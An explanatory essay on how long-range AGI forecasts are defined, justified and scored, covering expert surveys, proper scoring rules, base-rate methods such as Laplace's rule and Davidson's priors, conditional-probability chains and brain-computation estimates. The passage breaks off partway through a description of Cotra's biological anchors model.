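# Long-range forecasts of artificial general intelligence: how they are justified and tested

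## What a long-range AGI forecast says and how it can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people across a very wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Definitions vary. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, quotes a 1997 definition from international security, which counts a system as AGI if it could be used almost anywhere that industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from systems on a par with unskilled people at non-physical tasks to systems that outperform every skilled person.

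In AI research, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, and timelines differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that AI good enough to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would likely arrive during 2027. Half a year earlier, the typical member of a large expert panel had put AGI around the middle of the century. People who expect a wait of decades draw on evidence about how often comparable breakthroughs have happened, how much computation a brain does, how far AI can speed up its own development, how slowly robots have improved, and how AI researchers answer surveys.

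The meaning of a "long" timeline has changed. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, which is what many defenders of "long" timelines now predict.

### Which event the date belongs to

Some of the disagreement between forecasters arises because they are predicting the dates of different events. Two of the most widely used targets come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The survey's first target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), arrives once machines working without human help can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better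 and more cheaply than people. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

| Target | What has to be true | Includes physical work? | A median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning work | AI equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | 2030 (Daniel Kokotajlo, in Forethought) |
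| Remote work | AI can do the jobs that people do entirely through a computer | No | 2045 (Ege Erdil, in Forethought) |
| HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | 2047 (Grace and colleagues) |
| FAOL | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes | 2116 (Grace and colleagues) |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Not necessarily | 2038 (Ord's own, on a looser definition) |

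Some of these targets include others. Machines that can do every task can also do every remote job, so a consistent forecaster can't expect HLMI before the automation of remote work. Similar dates can therefore reflect different expectations. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 for work done through a computer, while the surveyed researchers give 2047 for HLMI. He would presumably add some years for plumbing and surgery, which would make his forecast for HLMI later than theirs.

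Forecasts about physical work can refer to two dates, when the first robot can do the job and when there are enough robots to matter. HLMI and FAOL require only the first. The dates differ because robots are harder to copy than software. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that humanoid robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks. Factories would still need motors, parts and time to build them.

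Transformative AI requires an actual effect on the world, so it can arrive well after AI becomes capable of having that effect. It could also come before HLMI, if AI that only reasons sped up science while people still did physical work such as wiring. Ord uses the term more loosely, for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 2038 date applies only to that definition.

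The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are about 70 years apart, and the difference in definitions does not explain the gap. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, or very nearly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, attributes the later date to FAOL requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording rules out that reading, though some respondents may have read it that way. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the FAOL question followed several questions about particular jobs, including one the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated. The dates of 2047 for HLMI and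 2116 for FAOL may therefore be the same researchers' forecasts of nearly the same event.

### An expert forecast in detail

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results.

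LEAP's AGI is a system on commercial sale that passes two tests. It must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, and on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. And running it must cost no more than five times what the equivalent human labor costs. Compared with HLMI this is easier in two ways: robots play no part, and the machine may be much more expensive than the person. (A footnote to the same article describes the target as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.)

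The panel itself settles the question. Respondents gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. This avoids an argument over who decides, but it makes the forecast about the future opinions of a panel, which could be slow to recognize such a system, judge wrongly, or no longer exist by 2080. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes an earlier problem with this format, in which LEAP reported answers about a share of future panelists as if they were the probability of an event.

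The median expert answered 80%. The institute then asked for the year, supposing that it does happen, and the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. It is easy to come away from this believing that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050, and the article's own heading, which speaks of "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", does not help. Those years apply only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get the plain chance of AGI by a given year, multiply by 0.8:

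- by 2039, 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall probability reaches 50% in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Since 62.5% is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, a straight line between them puts that year at 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is 40%.

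The conversion treats the group's medians as if they were one person's forecast, but the expert with the median answer to "will it happen this century?" may not be the one with the median answer to "when?" In an invented example with three experts, the first gives a 95% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. The second gives 80% and 30%. The third thinks present methods will either work soon or fail altogether, and gives 40% and 80%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three experts' individual forecasts imply chances of AGI by 2050 of about 48%, 24% and 32%, with a median of 32%. The converted LEAP figures could be off by a similar amount in either direction.

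Medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts in LEAP's earlier waves to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If the AGI question is similar, pooling every expert's distribution would give a range considerably wider than 2039 to 2065.

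### Scoring a probability, and scoring a date

To score a forecast, someone must first resolve it, which means settling it as true or false under criteria fixed in advance. After many resolutions, one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is whether events she gave a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Ten such events are too few to tell. If seven happened, her record would look well calibrated, but even if the true frequency were 60%, seven or more would happen 38% of the time. With a hundred events and a true frequency of 60%, seventy or more would happen less than 3% of the time, so a larger record makes it easier to distinguish a true frequency of 70% from one of 60%.

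AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody will ever have a hundred resolved questions about its arrival on which to score a forecaster. The best available substitute is the same forecaster's record on other questions, but it is unclear how much a good record on next year's events indicates accuracy about 2050.

Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still be unhelpful. If a tenth of the events in a set happen, a person who gives each one a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish the likelier events from the rest. Forecasting tournaments therefore use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs.

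The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 90% would raise the expected score to 0.25.

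The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and scores nearer zero are better. The same 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ in how much they separate confident mistakes. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to AGI by 2030, another gives 0.1%, and AGI arrives by then. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore more informative for AGI forecasts, where people disagree about whether an early arrival is unlikely or practically impossible.

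Dates need one more step. A forecaster who gives a probability for each year has in effect answered a series of yes-or-no questions (AGI by 2030? by 2040?), and each of those has a Brier score. Adding them up gives a score for the whole timeline. With a check every ten years, two invented forecasts do as follows:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 | Score if AGI arrives in 2035 | Score if AGI arrives in 2055 |
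|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| Long | 5% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 0.45 |

If AGI arrives in 2035, for example, the long forecast scores 0.05² for 2030, when AGI has not arrived, and 0.8², 0.6² and 0.5² for the later dates, when it has. Statisticians use the continuous ranked probability score to apply the same check at every instant. If F(t) is the forecast probability of arrival by time t, and T is the true arrival time, the score is the integral over t of F(t)² before T and (F(t) − 1)² after it. It is proper because the score at each instant is a Brier score.

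Conveniently, the parts of the forecast can be scored one at a time, as their dates pass. At the end of 2030, a judge could fill in the first column without knowing anything about 2055. But the judge would need to know whether AGI had arrived, and Ord doubts that this will be obvious. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which climbers can see plainly from below, but once they are in the mist, they can't agree on when they entered it. He notes that an article in *Nature* has already argued that current systems qualify as AGI.

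### What a quiet year is worth

Even if forecasts of early AGI are wrong, a few years without AGI would provide surprisingly little evidence against them.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. Suppose two forecasters each assume a constant hazard rate, but one has a median of 25 years until AGI and the other has a median of 3. The chance of no AGI then halves every 25 years for the first and every 3 years for the second, so their yearly hazards are about 2.7% and 20.6%. The first forecaster gives two years without AGI a probability of 0.973² ≈ 0.95, and the second gives it 0.794² ≈ 0.63, so both consider it more likely than not. If those two years pass without AGI, the evidence favors the longer forecast by 0.95 to 0.63, or about 1.5 to 1. An observer who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now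 give the longer one a probability of about 60%. The ratio would take more than eleven years without AGI to reach 10 to 1.

The observer would learn far more if AGI arrived within two years. The short forecaster gave that a 37% chance and the long forecaster about 5%, so an arrival would favor the short forecast by nearly 7 to 1.

Real forecasts don't have perfectly constant hazards, but the LEAP medians come fairly close. The converted figures imply a hazard of about 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% from then to 2050, 2.7% to 2065 and 2% for the rest of the century. Forecasts of early arrival tend to have a peak followed by a long tail. One example is a forecast by Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI equal to top experts at cognitive tasks. In the distribution that Ord reproduces, the most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030,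 and a tenth of the probability lies beyond 2050. Had he kept to that forecast, he would have given a 73% chance of reaching the end of 2028 without such a system, while someone with a 25-year median would have given perhaps 92%. That outcome would therefore favour the longer forecast by only about 1.3 to 1. Ord expects people to declare Kokotajlo and his co-authors discredited if 2027 goes by without incident, but on these numbers they would have little reason to.

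A narrow forecast can lose a lot of credit if it misses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, and 2030 ends without such AI, the evidence will favor the forecast with the 25-year median over his by about 17 to 1. As years pass, a forecast gains or loses credit only in proportion to the probability it gave them, and most long forecasts give the early years very little.

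Milestones can provide more evidence if the two sides expect different results. Suppose people with the short view give some result an 80% chance by next year and people with the long view give it 20%. Either outcome would then favor one view by 4 to 1. The two forecasters above would need nearly seven years without AGI to reach that ratio. Two such results favoring the same view would raise it to 16 to 1 if they were independent, but two results on the same trend are not.

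A result that both sides expect equally doesn't favor either one. LEAP's spring survey has one question on which the groups nearly agreed and one on which they didn't, both about METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a given success rate. For the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, the experts' median was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3, so no outcome could do much to show which group was right. Asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, the experts answered 2030, the superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037.

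Even when people give different forecasts for a milestone, its outcome may not test their underlying disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Erdil with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. They differ mainly over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress toward HLMI, rather than how fast the scores will rise. A record score would therefore not help resolve their disagreement, but evidence about whether high-scoring systems were taking over whole jobs would bear on it directly.

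Forecasters do revise their dates when such evidence comes in, and sometimes they move them earlier, which quiet years alone could not do. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He revised it partly because measured time horizons were doubling faster than he had thought, and partly because one new model impressed him so much that he cut the horizon he judged necessary from three years to one. By November, Lifland and colleagues had moved the date again, to 2027, based on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. That estimate is rather uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

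## Estimates from base rates and chains of conditions

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened, used as a starting probability for the next one. AGI has no past cases, but a forecaster can still count the years of failed attempts or use the rate for other ambitious inventions. Neither method requires a theory of how intelligence works.

### Seventy years without success

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and initially assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

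For AGI, each year of research is a trial that might have succeeded. The count usually starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. For any given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and averaging that over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance of m more years without AGI, after n years without it:

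(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

At the end of 2026, n is 70, so the chance that AGI arrives in the next year is 1 − 71/72, or 1/72. The chance that it arrives in the 24 years to 2050 is 1 − 71/95, or about 25%. The chance of arrival reaches 50% when m is 71, in 2097.

Counting months instead of years hardly changes this, because the estimate in effect depends on how long the future period is relative to the past. Counting effort instead of time makes a large difference. Suppose that each year of one researcher's work is a trial, and that the total work ever done on AI doubles every ten years. The next ten years will then contain as many trials as all of history so far, so the rule gives an even chance of AGI within ten years instead of 71, and about 81% by 2050. The effect is larger still if each unit of computation is a trial, because a tenfold rise in the total gives a 90% chance of AGI, and the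 total can rise tenfold in a few years.

### Davidson's repair of the rule

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, begins by criticizing Laplace's assumption. Applied in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and a forecast that starts far too high is still too high after 70 years of failure.

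Davidson defines AGI as a program, or set of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told only, once a year, how much research and computation had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He asks what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive. The answer depends on four choices: what counts as a trial, when to start counting trials, the chance that the first one succeeds, and how fast failures should lower that chance.

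The first-trial probability matters most. If it is 1/N, then with Davidson's usual setting for the speed of updating, the chance of m more failures after n failures is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To choose N, Davidson looked at four kinds of comparison:

- Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he settles on 1/300, equivalent to a 25% chance in a century. He considers this the most informative comparison.
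- Transformative technologies that researchers are trying to build now. If there are ten of them and fewer than one is likely to arrive per two decades, each should get less than 1/100 a year.
- Developments that transformed work and society. Assuming that history contains two, he gets a ceiling of 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians have resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. The data here are the best of the four and the resemblance to AGI is the weakest.

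He calls all four arguments "fairly weak", favors a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and takes 1/300 as his central value. The last column of the table below applies his formula through the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | AGI by 2050, as seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 25% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 6.1% |
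| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 2.2% |

The start date makes less difference. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.2% if every year counts equally, but only to about 3% when Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it.

He measures research effort by counting each 1% increase in the total as a trial, rather than each researcher-year. This avoids the explosive results above and fits the belief that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort required. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research in general, so it was getting through trials faster than a typical field. That raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. When a trial is instead a 1% increase in the computation used for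 the largest training run, the estimate is 15%, partly because he gives more weight to later start dates in that case.

For his overall estimate, he gives 30% weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI the highest probability of arriving before 2020. The result is an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He also calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, as it did, the 2036 estimate would drop to 4.6%, largely because fewer years would be left.

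One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the report, objected that the method is "useless" because a "first trial" for AGI isn't clearly defined and can't have a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the method doesn't need trials, because it amounts to a probability distribution over how much total time, research or computation AGI will take. Someone can judge that distribution directly without believing that each year is a random draw. This seems right, but it means that the results are no more reliable than the judgment behind the 1/300 figure, and Davidson thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

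Under this approach, the decades of failure that people sometimes cite as evidence that AGI is far off greatly lower an estimate only if it started high. Someone who put the chance of AGI at 1/1000 a year in 1956 would have lowered it only to 1/1070 after 70 years of failure, so they had nearly all of their doubt from the start.

The method deliberately leaves out how capable AI has become. Suppose someone starts from the table's 6.1% for 2050 and judges that AI as capable as that of 2026 is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. This multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability to about 39%, close to the 40% implied by the LEAP experts' answers. From Laplace's 25%, the same update gives 77%. The base rate doesn't determine whether the multiplier should be two, ten or a hundred, which is most of what people who forecast AGI in 2026 disagree about.

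### How far have we come?

The economist Robin Hanson did AI research from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he reported asking researchers with two decades in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered in the previous twenty years. He and a few others at a conference on probability in AI estimated 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

If an area of AI research covers a fraction f of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years and continues at the same pace, the rest will take 20 × (1 − f)/f years. That is 180 years if f is 10% and 380 years if f is 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away "and maybe a great many centuries".

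Until 2017, Hanson continued to ask researchers how far their areas had moved toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy. Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, which implies another 80 years at that pace, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping, which implies about 2,000. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction had already passed human level before the twenty years began. Hanson asked about areas as people had defined them twenty years earlier, because a list drawn up afterward would favor those that had gone well.

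The arithmetic is very sensitive to acceleration. If an area has come 5% of the way in 20 years and its pace doubles every decade, both before and after the survey, it needs about 39 more years, compared with 380 at a constant pace. Nobody Hanson asked in 2012 or 2013 reported acceleration, but four of the people he asked between 2014 and 2016 did, and three of them placed it in just the last few years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same extrapolation to a larger survey from 2016, in which 67% of respondents said that progress was speeding up. The extrapolation gives a wait of 372 years from the answers of Hanson's respondents, 36 years from those of the larger survey's respondents, and 142 years from the subset of the larger survey with at least 20 years in their area. Newcomers were presumably judging a shorter and more recent period, so acceleration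 may explain part of the gap.

The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, people see the full size of a problem like AGI only after solving parts of it, so the work they think remains grows as they make progress. If so, "10% of the way" was too high, and AGI will take longer than that figure implied.

Of the two errors, ignoring acceleration has mattered more so far, at least for language. Extending Cardie's estimate of 20% in two decades in a straight line from 2013 gives only another 10% by 2023, but by then language models were writing essays and passing the bar exam. Progress in robotic grasping has not so obviously outpaced a straight-line projection. If a forecast requires human-level performance in every area, the date depends on the slowest area, where Hanson's method may be more accurate.

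AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a more general version of his view. Hanson thinks the current boom looks, from the outside, like earlier ones. If progress is not lumpy and nobody knows how much remains, he sees little reason to think that AGI is five years away rather than that the work is half done. Asking the 2012 question again would be an easy way to test part of this.

### Multiplying the conditions

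Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave a much lower estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay they entered in an Open Philanthropy contest. They took the contest's definition of AGI to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This excludes an AI that surpasses everyone but is expensive, as well as a cheap one with gaps in its abilities. To reach their estimate, they listed ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

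| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | What anyone can check in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Little, until such a system exists |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | How much real-world practice AI needs to learn a physical job |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | Hourly cost on work AI already does; computation per dollar of chip |
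| Industry makes cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | Robot prices and yearly output |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | Wafer output and generating capacity |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | Whether rules have caused a long delay |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | Whether an AI incident has caused one |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | Whether chip supply from Taiwan continues |
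| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | Whether one is under way |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | Whether investment has collapsed |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The top five rows multiply to 1.1%, so the wars and pandemics matter less than they seem to. No single row is extreme, and the geometric mean is about 58%. A forecaster who gave every condition 80% would get 11%, and one who gave each 90% would get 35%. Small differences in optimism, repeated across all ten conditions, therefore produce large differences in the result.

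Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, criticized the method in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by calculating the chance that all five will be above average. That gives 1 in 32, but the correct answer is 1 in 2.

Sanders replied that the probabilities are conditional. This does answer a simpler complaint about correlation. If two conditions each have a 50% chance but always succeed or fail together, the chance of both is 50%, not 25%. A forecaster will get this right by giving the second condition a 100% chance if the first is met. Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer had estimated their probabilities this way, and that some of them would be far lower without progress toward AGI.

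But this reply doesn't answer Christiano's point that the conditions may not be necessary. The product is the chance that all ten hold, which equals the chance of AGI only if AGI requires every one of them. Better algorithms can make up for scarce chips. Very capable AI might manage with existing robot bodies, while weaker AI would need much better ones. AI that could do research but not plumbing might speed up work on everything else in the table, and Christiano thought any forecast of AGI should give this possibility a great deal of weight. Sanders suggested that their biggest disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. Sanders still maintained that existing robot bodies aren't good enough, because if they were, companies would already be hiring people abroad to operate them remotely for $1 an hour, and they rarely do.

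The cost condition is the hardest to reject, since the contest's definition requires AI to be no more expensive than people. It also has the lowest probability in the table, 16%, which rests on a disputed estimate of how much computation human-level work needs. Even if this condition were certain to be met, the product would be only 2.5%. Reaching a substantial probability requires rejecting several of the other conditions as well, as Christiano did.

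He was also puzzled about what the war figure measured. Sanders explained that 70% was the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, and that delays matter because AGI, if it came at all, would probably come late in the period. The derailment rows therefore depend on the top five rows. Anyone who expects AGI by 2030 should also assign a lower probability to war delaying it past 2043.

Three and a half years after the essay, the derailment estimates have changed least. If the risk was spread evenly over the period, getting this far without a derailment raises the combined chance of avoiding all five from 38% to about 45%. The learning condition has had a more direct test. Sanders's main example of slow learning was the self-driving car, which needed fleets, human supervisors and millions of miles on real roads. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but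 only after all that practice. A robot that learned an unfamiliar trade in a few days would be much stronger evidence against the 40% estimate. A useful test of the cost condition would compare the full cost of a finished job, including failed attempts and the wages of whoever checks the work, with $25 for each hour a person would have needed.

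## Estimates from the computation done by the brain

Base-rate forecasts count every year since 1956 as a failed attempt at AGI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought most of those attempts could not have succeeded because their computers were too weak. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that AI programs ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, because researchers moved to cheaper machines as fast as computers improved. Moravec rated 1 MIPS as barely the power of an insect's brain. If he was right, those thirty years are poor evidence about what a computer as powerful as a human brain could do, and the useful question is when such computers will arrive.

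### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec began with the retina, which neuroscientists understood better than the rest of the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that it detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

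Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec gave no independent reason for choosing a thirtieth over a third or a thousandth.

Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He therefore extrapolated to the date when $1,000 would buy that much computing power, which he put in the 2020s. He allowed more time for the machines to become intelligent, predicting in *Rise of the Robots* that robots with computers this fast would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

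The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his estimate on the connections between neurons instead. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach around 2020. His figure is 200 times Moravec's, but this delays the date by less than eight years if computers double in power every year, as Moravec thought they were doing in the late 1990s.

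Moravec's hardware forecast did fairly well. Gaming graphics cards that cost about $2,000 now do roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second.

### Carlsmith's range

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, revisited the question for Open Philanthropy with the help of more than 30 experts. He asked how many floating-point operations (FLOP) per second would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. A FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A number that is enough may be far above the minimum, just as a bridge built with 100,000 bricks might have needed far fewer with a better design.

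| Method | How it works | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Model the signals between neurons, and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Scale up from a program that classifies images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Functional (retina) | Scale up from programs that imitate the retina | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | Find the most that physics allows on the brain's 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ |
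| Communication | Compare how fast brains and computers move information | From 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gave the mechanistic method the most weight. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. He thought each neuron most plausibly fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Simple models of how a signal affects the receiving neuron use about 1 FLOP per signal, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He checked that this range would also cover computing whether each neuron fires, and plausibly learning too. The brain also has slower and less precise forms of signaling, which he guessed would add little to the total.

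The visual cortex estimate starts with a program that classifies an image using 10⁹ FLOP. At ten images a second, it needs 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much, and that the brain uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity for this task. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He calls these inputs "very made-up", so the estimate's agreement with the mechanistic range supports that range only mildly.

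The physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The limit applies to computers that erase bits with every operation, and the brain may not work that way. Carlsmith still thought the true requirement was probably below this limit, partly because several experts were confident that it was.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. The uncertainty is large in both directions. Scaling up one detailed model of a single neuron would give 10²¹ for the whole brain, while redundancy among neurons might allow a program to do the same work with less than 10¹³.

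### Why the hardware isn't enough

In 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, hundreds of times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized this problem and gave separate arguments that the software would follow. One route would be whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in a detailed simulation, but that depends on scanning and neuroscience as well as fast computers.

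Machine learning makes it possible to estimate roughly how much computation it would take to develop the software. Training uses computation and data to produce a program that nobody knew how to write, and it involves running the system many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from about 5 million games. The amount of computation needed for training therefore depends partly on the amount needed to run the system, which an estimate for the brain can help approximate.

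The simplest estimate treats a person's upbringing as the training run. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. AI companies have since trained models with many times that much computation and have not produced AGI, so current methods learn much less from each operation than a child does, or a child starts with much of what it needs from evolution.

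### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built a forecast of transformative AI (TAI) on Carlsmith's work, also for Open Philanthropy. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system using the methods of 2020. She then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Her main formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × N

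F is the amount of computation the model does per second of human thought. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because the model designs of 2020 seemed crude compared with the brain.

N is the number of rounds of practice the model needs. In the scaling law she used, N grows with the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. Typical neural networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per run, and she thought between 0.1 and 10 runs per second would match the speeds at which humans speak, read and react. From these ranges she settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the number of synapses in the brain.

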